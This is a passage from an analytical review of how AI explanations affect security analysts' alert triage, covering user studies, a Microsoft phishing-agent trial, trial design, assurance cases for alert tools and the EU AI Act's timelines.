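The 12 analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues, who classified 83% of cases correctly but named the actual cause in only 39% of the explanations they gave for those, provide a baseline. Their SOC had no AI tools in operation, and the researchers banned AI during the test. Some cases were much harder to explain than others:

| Case | Correct classifications, out of 12 | Valid explanations, out of 12 |
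|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Malicious script, already quarantined | 10 | 4 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | 9 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 23, one more than the paper's total. Even the 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases were false alarms and an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%.

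The developer traffic was the hardest case to explain because the business rule behind it didn't appear in the logs. The connectivity-check case had more than 31,000 logged events, and many analysts overlooked the one domain name that explained them. That case also shows how hard it is to establish the right answer, since the paper lists it as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote. In the Wi-Fi case, analysts had to combine clues from several log fields.

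Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while another who rated their SOC ability as low gave several valid ones. A third was highly confident and finished in 18 of the 30 minutes without looking at the detailed fields of each alert. Moosmann and colleagues credit their three best performers with comparing several log fields and consulting the asset database. This may be good practice, but in the paper's results another analyst gave more valid explanations than two of those three.

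Participants often complained that they lacked information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. A tool that found the relevant facts could therefore help them even if it didn't explain anything about a model.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

The most informative trial tested a Microsoft product and came from Microsoft itself. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 outside security analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Each analyst judged 25 emails. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

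- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the emails that the AI agent had judged malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had set the order.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the same order as the Blind group, along with the agent's verdicts and a short written reason for each. Bono also told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct.

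The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to non-malicious and attached the reason given for a harmless email of the same kind. For example, he gave a message impersonating Microsoft 365 the reason used to clear a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

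The main result is that the Aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure is partly a calculation, based on the assumption that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest, but the Aware group actually judged all 25. Bono applied the same assumption to the Blind group and concluded that about 83% of the gain came from filtering the queue and 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations.

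Most of the gain is the arithmetic result of filtering out harmless emails. About 12% of the emails in the collection were malicious, so removing all the harmless ones makes malicious emails more than eight times as common in the queue. The figure of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes. Analysts could then score perfectly by agreeing with every verdict, but the Aware group confirmed only 88% of the correct malicious verdicts, so in that scenario human review made the result worse than the agent's own.

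Bono also calculated the gain for a less favourable case, in which 20% of emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of them and 80% of its malicious verdicts are correct. The gain fell to 3.1 times. With an agent this accurate, the analysts and the agent together would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjustment for experience, the difference was four percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono takes this to mean that the extra speed didn't reduce protection. But he had suggested that a loss of up to three points was acceptable, and the trial was too small to rule out a larger one.

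### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

The planted errors are the most useful part of the trial. This table rearranges Bono's results to show how often analysts called an email malicious:

| Email and agent's verdict | Control | Aware | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 82% | 88% | +6 |
| Harmless, agent wrongly said malicious | 48% | 54% | +6 |
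| Malicious, agent wrongly said harmless | 83% | 54% | −29 |
| Harmless, agent correct | 35% | 14% | −21 |

The Aware group missed 46% of the planted false negatives, while the control group missed 17% of the same emails. Each analyst saw only one of these emails, so about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group missed theirs, compared with nine of 52 in the control group. Bono says the Aware group did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the small changes in the first two rows support him, but the agent's "harmless" verdicts had a much larger effect.

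In both halves of the table, the agent's wrong verdicts swayed analysts at least as much as its correct ones. If the explanations had helped analysts judge the agent's reasoning, the wrong verdicts should have swayed them less. Among emails that the agent gave the same verdict, the Aware group was no better than the control group at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

Yet combining these percentages with the mix of emails in each queue shows that the Aware group was more accurate overall, at about 83% compared with 68% for the control group. The agent was right about 23 of every 25 emails, so an analyst who accepted every verdict without reading the emails would have scored 92%. Higher accuracy with an AI is therefore weak evidence of better judgement when the AI is more accurate than the people it assists.

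Some of this deference was sensible under the pay scheme, which gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email, one for a harmless email, and a bonus for speed. If 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts are right, agreeing with one earns 0.95 points on average and disagreeing earns 0.2. Among the 20 emails per queue that the agent judged harmless, seeing its output prevented about four false alarms and caused about 0.29 additional misses. For a SOC, that deference is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms, and a successful phishing attack can easily do more.

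Bono proposes letting the agent close the emails it judges harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent would also close some malicious emails that analysts would have caught. In a batch of 1,000 emails with 118 malicious ones, an agent that catches 80% of them would miss about 24. At the Aware group's rate, analysts would find 13 of those, but they would have to read nearly 900 more emails to do it.

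The trial can't show what the explanations contributed. No group saw verdicts without explanations, so the 17% share of the gain and the 46% miss rate both reflect the agent's output as a whole. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the explanation was in a separate text file, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it. The order of the emails could also have mattered. The Aware group saw its planted miss in a long run of harmless emails, but the control group saw its emails in random order. The Blind group's miss rate would help separate the effect of order from that of the verdict, but the published comparison omits it.

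Two other large trials also don't isolate the effect of explanations, because they compared having an AI assistant with having none. Ndichu and colleagues describe an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the company's Copilot assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed and Consistency* (2025) reports that more than 140 participants investigated alerts 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately with AI. The alliance ran that study with Dropzone AI, which sells the assistant.

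### Comparing styles of explanation

If explanations do help, a SOC still has to choose how to present them. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles in a test with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

- A confidence display showed the AI's certainty as a bar or shading.
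- A written rationale gave its reasons in two or three sentences.
- A counterfactual stated what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying other values.
- A hybrid showed a confidence bar, with a written rationale available on request.

| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Judgements changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
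| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, perhaps because participants used them to test the AI's logic. The hybrid was slightly more accurate than counterfactuals and took less effort, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Participants made 96 judgements with each style, and got about 16 more right with the best style than with the worst.

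Rajhans had no group without explanations, so even the hybrid may be no better than a verdict without an explanation. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong. If it was usually right, the style with the highest accuracy could simply be the most persuasive one. Rajhans calls the trust scores "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, and more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. The count of changed judgements is also ambiguous because it includes changes from right to wrong.

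Some of the behaviour Rajhans recorded suggests overreliance. Participants read the written rationales quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and novices tended to trust them too much. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

How much an explanation includes may matter as much as its style. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which groups of features investigators used in the past and picks out the relevant ones for a new alert. It learned from simulated investigators because real records were scarce. The researchers tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

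Participants were right 65.4% of the time and took 187 seconds per alert when they saw all the features, compared with 86.5% and 142 seconds when they saw only the selected ones. They had SHAP explanations in both conditions and reported using them about equally, so the test measured the effect of showing fewer features rather than the effect of explanations. Participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52 with the selected features, and seven of those were for one type of alert, harmless traffic that was hard for the AI to classify. All 13 participants got that type wrong when they saw all the features.

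When participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and all 13 again got the confusing harmless alert wrong. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Participants also told Singh and colleagues that the two views sometimes seemed like two versions of the assistant that disagreed. These novices did better without the option to see everything, but experienced analysts might not, since they would be better able to use the additional information. Participants trusted the explanations slightly less with the selected features than with the full set, even though their accuracy was much higher, so a SOC shouldn't rely on trust ratings instead of measuring decisions.

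### What analysts ask for

Interviews can show what analysts want from explanations, but not whether those explanations would improve their decisions. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov showed ten people who worked in or supported a SOC two similar alerts, a conventional one from a written rule and one from a neural network with SHAP and LIME explanations. Some valued seeing features they would never have thought to check. As a group, they thought that neither kind of alert was quicker to analyse and that the machine-learning alert required more skill.

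One of the top SHAP features in that example was a field indicating that an internet packet had no further header. This might be a useful clue that analysts usually overlook, or a quirk of the public dataset used to train the model. The interviews could not establish which. Eriksson and Grov had expected analysts to want the model's details hidden, but many wanted to understand the whole model, not just the reasons for one alert. Knowing what the model generally relies on could help them recognise such quirks in the data.

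In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC analysts and interviewed 24. Interviewees wanted a short reason for the alert, evidence such as a known malicious domain, and a clear next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions during live work. Their preferences also varied by job. Tier 1 analysts preferred brief summaries, tier 2 analysts wanted an account linking several alerts, and tier 3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked. These preferences support Paredes and colleagues' proposal for domain-specific explanations.

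Participants were also willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a reason to invest in explanations, but the same willingness could lead to overreliance. The planted errors in Microsoft's trial came with explanations of this kind. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) identifies overreliance as a central concern among SOC staff who discussed using language models.

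Rastogi and colleagues also report that an interface with explanations adapted to each analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a simulated SOC. They don't say how many people took part or how they assigned them, so the result is weak evidence. Their curve, which shows trust rising with moderate detail and falling with too much, summarizes interview comments and doesn't measure how well analysts performed.

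### An AI companion in a working SOC

A laboratory test can't show whether analysts stay careful when they use a tool every day. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an AI companion for it. The companion searches the SOC's logs and outside databases, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst decides what to file. The study covers 108 tickets (records of alerts under investigation) that six analysts handled with the companion between April and July 2026.

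Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but their verdict matched the companion's on only 67% and they kept its recommendation on 69%, so they were evidently doing more than copying. The companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a private tunnel through an internet service. The analysts had context that the companion lacked, because they knew such tunnels are unremarkable on a network where students run their own devices.

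The analysts' corrections went mostly in one direction. In all seven cases where the two verdicts directly conflicted, the companion's was malicious and the analyst's was benign. None of the companion's 38 benign drafts became malicious in the final report. The companion may have been right all 38 times, but we would also expect this pattern if analysts question malicious verdicts more readily than benign ones, as Microsoft's trial suggests. Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so the data would not show an error if the companion and the analyst both called a real attack benign.

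The researchers found that analysts would not rely on the companion's written summaries of database searches, even when the summaries were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the companion attach a screenshot of each source page. Its use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The report layout also changed later in the study, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise the screenshots caused. They are a plausible cause because they let analysts check a summary quickly, and other research finds that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking quick.

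A screenshot, like a citation, doesn't prove the conclusion drawn from it. One alert cited a known piece of malware as background documentation, and the companion looked it up and wrote about it as if it had been on the machine under investigation. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. Another analyst caught an invented web address by asking the companion where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues regard such cases as signs that analysts stayed vigilant.

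These analysts might well be more careful than the outside participants in Microsoft's trial. They put their names to the reports, all had at least six months' experience in that SOC, and management had not formally approved the companion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's tendency to rely too much on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and their accountability. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if a SOC officially adopted the companion.

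### Separating persuasion from better judgement

An explanation that improves judgement should make analysts more likely to accept correct outputs and less likely to accept wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation makes them more likely to accept both. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of alerts and that a trial produces these results:

| What analysts see | Accept correct verdicts | Accept wrong verdicts | Overall accuracy |
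|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80% | 45% | 79% |
| Verdict and a persuasive explanation | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Verdict and a useful explanation | 90% | 30% | 89% |

Analysts accept twice as many wrong verdicts with the persuasive explanation as with the useful one, but overall accuracy differs by only about one percentage point. A trial therefore has to include wrong outputs and report the results for those separately. If there are enough real mistakes, using them with the reasons the AI gave at the time would be better than planting false ones. Bono made sure that his false reasons didn't obviously conflict with the emails, whereas a real AI's explanation may contain contradictions that a careful reader would notice.

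The trial also needs a group that sees verdicts without explanations. The simplest sound design would assign analysts at random to four groups:

1. The alert alone.
2. The alert and the AI's verdict.
3. The alert, the verdict and the AI's explanation.
4. The alert, the verdict and a text of similar length and tone that contains no relevant evidence.

Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of the verdict, and comparing groups 2 and 3 shows the effect of adding the explanation. If groups 3 and 4 performed equally well, the explanation's content would have contributed nothing. All four groups should see the alerts in the same order, since order alone can affect speed and attention.

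Recording each analyst's judgement before and after seeing the AI's output would show who changed their mind and in which direction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). The 560 assessments include ones where the AI was right, so the experts were misled in more than 7% of the assessments where it was wrong.

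*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking analysts for a first judgement can itself reduce overreliance. Researchers could also measure this effect by asking only a random half of each group for one.

Studies that compare analysts' work with and without a tool should not give an analyst the same alert twice. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked through eight tickets both with and without an earlier version of the companion, and reported an average time saving of about 40%. The saving was 56% when they had already done the ticket by hand but only 4% when they used the companion first, so much of the apparent saving came from already knowing the ticket.

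Mistakes should count according to the harm they do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for this: escalate an alert if its probability of being an attack is at least

$$t^*=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}},$$

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much, analysts should escalate anything with a probability of about 9% or more. Their own evaluation simulated the analysts' decisions, so it says nothing about how people would respond. But a trial that paid and scored its participants by such costs would avoid rewarding them for accepting a reassuring verdict too easily.

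Realistic base rates are the hardest requirement to meet. One in five emails in Microsoft's trial queues was malicious, compared with about one in eight of the emails that employees reported. At NCSA, only one in 10,000 alerts was a true attack, so a random set of 25 would almost never contain one. Analysts who expect an attack every few minutes may also stay more alert than those who haven't seen one for months.

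A SOC could instead plant harmless simulated attacks in its ordinary queue over several months, with the analysts' prior consent and a supervisor who knows which alerts are tests. Suppose analysts who see only the AI's verdict miss 46% of the attacks it wrongly clears, and adding an explanation reduces this to 36%. If each analyst saw one such attack, a trial would need about 375 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each saw ten, it would need far fewer analysts, though more than a tenth as many, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Few SOCs have that many analysts, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

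## What can explanations prove in an assurance case?

Someone has to approve software before a SOC lets it decide which alerts its analysts see. Trials with analysts help, but the approver also needs to know how many breaches the tool misses, what information it uses, and whether anyone could later reconstruct its decisions. An assurance case, which safety engineers usually call a safety case, sets out the answers so that a critic can examine them.

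### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The tool sends at least 90% of real breaches to an analyst." Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a test in which the tool sent 59 of 61 simulated attacks to an analyst. The argument is the reason to think the evidence supports the claim. Here, part of the argument is statistical, because 59 out of 61 is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the tool would catch at least 90% of attacks like those in the test. The argument also depends on the simulated attacks being like the ones the company will face.

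A critic could accept the result and the statistics but still reject the claim. For example, the people who wrote the simulations may have used only techniques that the tool's developers already knew about. A fact like that defeats the claim, so the people who write an assurance case should look for such facts before somebody else finds them.

Assurance cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers design a system to a specification and then leave it unchanged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why assurance cases are harder to make for AI. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without warning. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend attaching conditions to claims, such as "while the tool runs on this version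 of the model and receives alerts only from the company's own network".

A review of 112 studies found some common weaknesses. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one is. If a SOC claims that its new tool is no worse than the old one, the claim means very little unless someone has counted the breaches the old one missed. At most 10% of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after deployment.

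### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, present AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. Applied to an alert tool, its six stages would look like this:

1. Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet. For a SOC, the main hazard is a breach that nobody investigates.
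2. They turn those requirements into something a tester can measure, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. They specify, collect and check the data. It has to include successful attacks, which made up only 0.01% of the alerts at NCSA.
4. They train the model and test it during development.
5. They verify the finished model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. They install the model and test it as part of the system, for instance by checking that high-scoring alerts actually reach the analysts' screens.

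Each stage ends with a piece of the written argument, and Hawkins and colleagues supply a pattern to fill in for each piece. If a stage gives a bad result, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that the requirements from stage 1 are correct and leaves their justification to the assurance case for the whole system. In a SOC, much of the disagreement will be about those requirements, such as how many missed breaches are acceptable and whether analysts have time for the alerts they receive. Hawkins and colleagues say that engineers may require less of the model if another component provides a backup. If the backup is a person, the engineers must account for people's tendency to trust automated output too much.

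None of the method's six stages consists of explaining the model. The method is mainly for models that finish training before they are used, so a tool that keeps learning from analysts' decisions would need additional checks.

### Arguments from the cause of a failure

Explanations have a more direct role in what Lee and colleagues call causal or explanatory arguments. In a root-cause argument, engineers justify confidence in a system by finding out why it failed and removing the cause. In Lee and colleagues' example, a system kept crashing after long use, and its engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating. They updated the part that manages memory, and the crashes stopped. In a dependability argument, engineers instead try to show that the design keeps faults from doing harm, for instance by handing control to a person when something breaks.

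Suppose an alert tool closes the alerts from three simulated attacks on a company's backup servers. A SHAP explanation shows that heavy night-time traffic lowered all three scores. The developers suspect that the model has learned to ignore such traffic because backups run at night, but the logs might also be incomplete, or the attacks might have been too quiet to detect. They repeat the same attacks at noon, and all three scores rise above the cut-off. The explanation helped the developers choose this test, but only the test results proved their suspicion.

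After a repair and another test, the developers could argue that the tool no longer makes this mistake, but not that it makes no others, because a root-cause argument covers only failures that somebody has noticed. Lee and colleagues also warn that this kind of reasoning depends on expert judgement and on how plausible an explanation seems, and that people may favour evidence for the cause they already suspect. They want developers to test a suspected cause and then measure how well the remedy works.

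A review of 112 studies classifies interpretability analysis, including feature attribution, as "mechanistic" evidence. It links only ten of the studies to such evidence, and more than 40 to tests of how a system behaves.

### A short case for an alert-allocation tool

Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day. A tool scores them, sends 200 to analysts and closes the rest. The assurance case's main claim is that the tool is acceptable for this job on the company's network for the next year, as long as the model doesn't change. Five narrower claims support it.

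| Claim | What an explanation adds | Other evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds real breaches | Clues to why it missed a particular attack | Its miss rate on realistic attacks that its developers haven't seen | Too many misses, or test attacks unlike real ones |
| It uses legitimate inputs | Signs that it relies on something it shouldn't | A list of its inputs, and tests that change one input at a time | A forbidden input, or a stand-in for one, that changes a decision |
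| It works under changed conditions | Ideas about which changes would harm it | Tests on later data, other sites and altered attacks | A miss rate above the limit after a change |
| Its operators catch its errors | Facts that an analyst can check | A trial that includes wrong outputs | Operators who accept wrong outputs or never see them |
| People can review its decisions later | A readable summary of each decision | Complete records, and a test that replays old decisions | A decision that nobody can reproduce |

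**Finding real breaches.** Explanations support this claim least. It needs a failure rate, which Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines as

$$\lambda=\frac{\#\{i: A(i)\text{ and not }G(i)\}}{\#\{i: A(i)\}}.$$

Here i is an input, A(i) means that the input meets the stated assumptions, G(i) means that the system does what its developers guarantee for that input, and # denotes the number of inputs. For the alert tool, A should mean that the alert comes from a real breach, and G that an analyst receives it. The requirement is then 1 − λ > 0.9.

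The choice of A matters because if A covered every alert and one in 10,000 came from a breach, a tool that closed them all would be wrong about only 0.01% of them while missing every breach. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure for classifiers in general that has the same problem, the probability of misclassifying a random input. It does require the inputs to follow the operational profile, which is the mix the system will meet in real use. The company's simulated attacks should follow that profile too.

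The company can't learn much from checking the alerts the tool closes. If one closed alert in 50,000 came from a breach, checking 1,000 at random would give about a 2% chance of finding one. The company therefore has to rely mostly on simulated attacks and records of breaches elsewhere, and the weakest part of its argument will be the assumption that these closely resemble future attacks. Burton thinks explanation methods can complement such tests, for instance by showing why a model failed on particular inputs, but may not directly measure the properties that lead to failures.

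**Using legitimate inputs.** Suppose the company has forbidden the tool to use an employee's nationality. If an attribution gives nationality a large share of the score, the company has good reason to stop and investigate. A share near zero is much weaker evidence that the tool ignores nationality, because attributions depend on the baseline and can vary from run to run. If nationality isn't among the model's inputs, the code proves that the tool doesn't use it directly, and a SHAP chart can't strengthen that proof.

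The model could still infer nationality from other data, such as the keyboard language. To check this, the company could compare false-alarm rates across nationalities for employees who log in from similar places at similar times. If nationality is an input, the company can take 1,000 old alerts, change only that field and score them again. One changed decision would disprove the claim. If no decision changes, the company has shown only that nationality made no difference to those 1,000 alerts.

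Explanations are useful for designing tests of whether the model works under changed conditions. If the model relies heavily on spikes in outgoing traffic, testers should simulate an attacker who copies data slowly. The result of that test would then be the evidence.

Lee and colleagues describe a type of claim that holds only within tested limits and requires the system to switch to a safe state outside them. For example, the alert tool might stop closing alerts if their number doubles or the company installs a new monitoring product. The company has to check that this fallback is safe, which it would not be if all 10,000 alerts went to a team that can handle 200. If a supplier updates the model, the company has to repeat the tests, because explanations of the old version are not evidence about the new one.

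The claim that explanations help analysts catch the tool's errors is weak for missed breaches, because analysts see only the 200 alerts that the tool sends them. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts recognised 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. At that rate, analysts who also opened a random 5% of the closed alerts would catch about one missed breach in 37. The company therefore shouldn't count human review as a serious safeguard against misses, however good the explanations are. The claim is more realistic for false alarms, because analysts do see those and an explanation may point them to a fact they can check.

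Someone reviewing a decision later needs to know what happened at the time. The company should store the alert as the tool received it, the model's version, the score, the cut-off and the analyst's response. It also has to store the rest of the queue, since an alert may have gone uninvestigated only because 200 others scored higher. If the tool selects some alerts at random, the record must include the draw.

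An explanation stored with the records of a decision saves the reviewer time. If a newer model writes the explanation six months later, it is a guess about why the decision was made. The company can test its records by asking someone outside the team to reproduce 100 old decisions chosen at random.

### Why one convincing explanation says little about the error rate

Imagine that the tool's supplier demonstrates it on a real attack. The tool ranks the attack first and gives an accurate explanation with links to the logs. As evidence about the miss rate, this is a sample of one. If a tool has caught all of n independent attacks, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

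$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a supplier's example shows a system catching one attack, the upper 95% confidence bound on the system's miss rate is 95%. The bound falls below 10% only after 29 attacks without a miss, and to 1% after 299. Because the supplier chose the example, it may be weaker evidence than a random sample of one attack.

The quality of the explanation adds something only if right decisions come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose 95% of the tool's decisions are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. The probability that a decision is right, given a convincing explanation, is

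$$\frac{0.95\times0.9}{0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.8}\approx95.5\%.$$

The explanation has raised the assessor's confidence in that decision by half a percentage point.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one alert does not show how often a tool makes errors. Suppose two tools score headquarters logins as in the earlier example, with 90 for a foreign login on a new device, but one of them also closes every alert from the branch office. For a headquarters login, both would produce the same shares of 45 and 35, and both explanations would be correct. A global explanation might not reveal the difference either, because a fault that affects 3% of alerts may hardly change an average over all of them.

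An assessor who read 300 explanations instead of one would know more about how the tool works, but to estimate its error rate she would still have to find out which of the 300 decisions were right.

### Can anyone show that an explanation is correct?

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues argue for using explanations in certification. They are specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, and they excluded cybersecurity from their scope. They think a precise and correct explanation of a model would give the certifying authority confidence by letting it assess the system with a proper understanding of the design. After an accident, an explanation could help investigators find the fault and work out which other situations it affects. It could also help operators, though someone who has to take over within seconds needs to know what the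 system does and where its limits are, not its internal logic.

The same white paper concedes that methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct "are still lacking". Since 2021, researchers have developed many tests of faithfulness, but none is generally accepted. The intrusion-detection studies also showed that similar tests can rank the same methods differently. This is a serious objection to using explanations to build confidence, because assessors, like analysts, can find an unfaithful explanation convincing and may then approve a tool they should have rejected.

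Afroogh and colleagues think that no explanation of an opaque model can be shown to be faithful. If an explanation matched the model completely, people could read it instead of the model, and the model would not be opaque. An explanation of an opaque model must therefore differ from the model, so it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

This argument applies to a simplified copy offered as a substitute for the whole model, but not to every statement about a model, because a statement can be true without describing the whole model. "This login would have scored 30 on a known device" fully answers a narrow question, and anyone with access to the model can check it by scoring the altered login. "The new device contributed 35 points" is harder to check, because an assessor would have to repeat the whole Shapley calculation with the same baseline.

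Assessors can also test an explanation method by checking whether it reveals faults planted in a model. Suppose developers train 40 copies of the alert tool and plant a fault in 20 of them, for instance by arranging the training data so that every attack comes from one time zone. An auditor who doesn't know which copies are faulty then tries to identify them from the explanations alone. If she finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only one of the others, the method is good at exposing that kind of fault in that kind of model, but she has learned little about whether it would expose faults that nobody thought to plant.

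An explanation method can help find faults without being fully reliable. If it wrongly suggests that the tool relies on the time zone, the developers spend an afternoon checking unnecessarily, but if it wrongly suggests that nothing is wrong and the company believes it, the company may suffer a breach. An explanation can therefore be good enough to cast doubt on a claim but not to support one. Even Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

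Dong and colleagues make a related distinction between debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible, and assessment testing, which estimates how often a system fails in use. Explanations belong mostly to debug testing. When developers use them to find and repair a fault, the tool improves, but the company still needs fresh attacks to measure the new miss rate. The old attacks guided the repair, so the tool will probably do better on them than on others.

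### What European law requires

Several European laws require some kind of explanation, but they apply to different situations, and some are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
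| AI Act, Article 4: support the AI literacy of staff | Applies since February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: transparency and human oversight for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| The same two articles for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86: right to an explanation | Applies since 2 August 2026, but depends on the postponed high-risk classification |
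| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15: information about automated decisions | Applies since May 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23: reports of significant incidents | Applies through national laws, which were due by October 2024 |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Neither article prescribes an explanation method, and the 2026 regulation did not change either article.

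Most alert tools will probably not count as high-risk. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so a tool that only ranks alerts at a power company would fall outside this category.

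The position is less clear for a tool that can act. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding rules. The amended Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If a tool could disconnect a water plant's controllers on its own, its owner would be unwise to rely on the recital. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats might be high-risk.

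A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered by the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month).

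The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An employee suspended because of an insider-threat score might qualify. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a customer of the water company couldn't use it even if the company's tool were high-risk under that heading. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

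Article 86 kept its original start date of August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies them doesn't apply until December 2027. On the most natural reading, nobody can use the right to an explanation before then.

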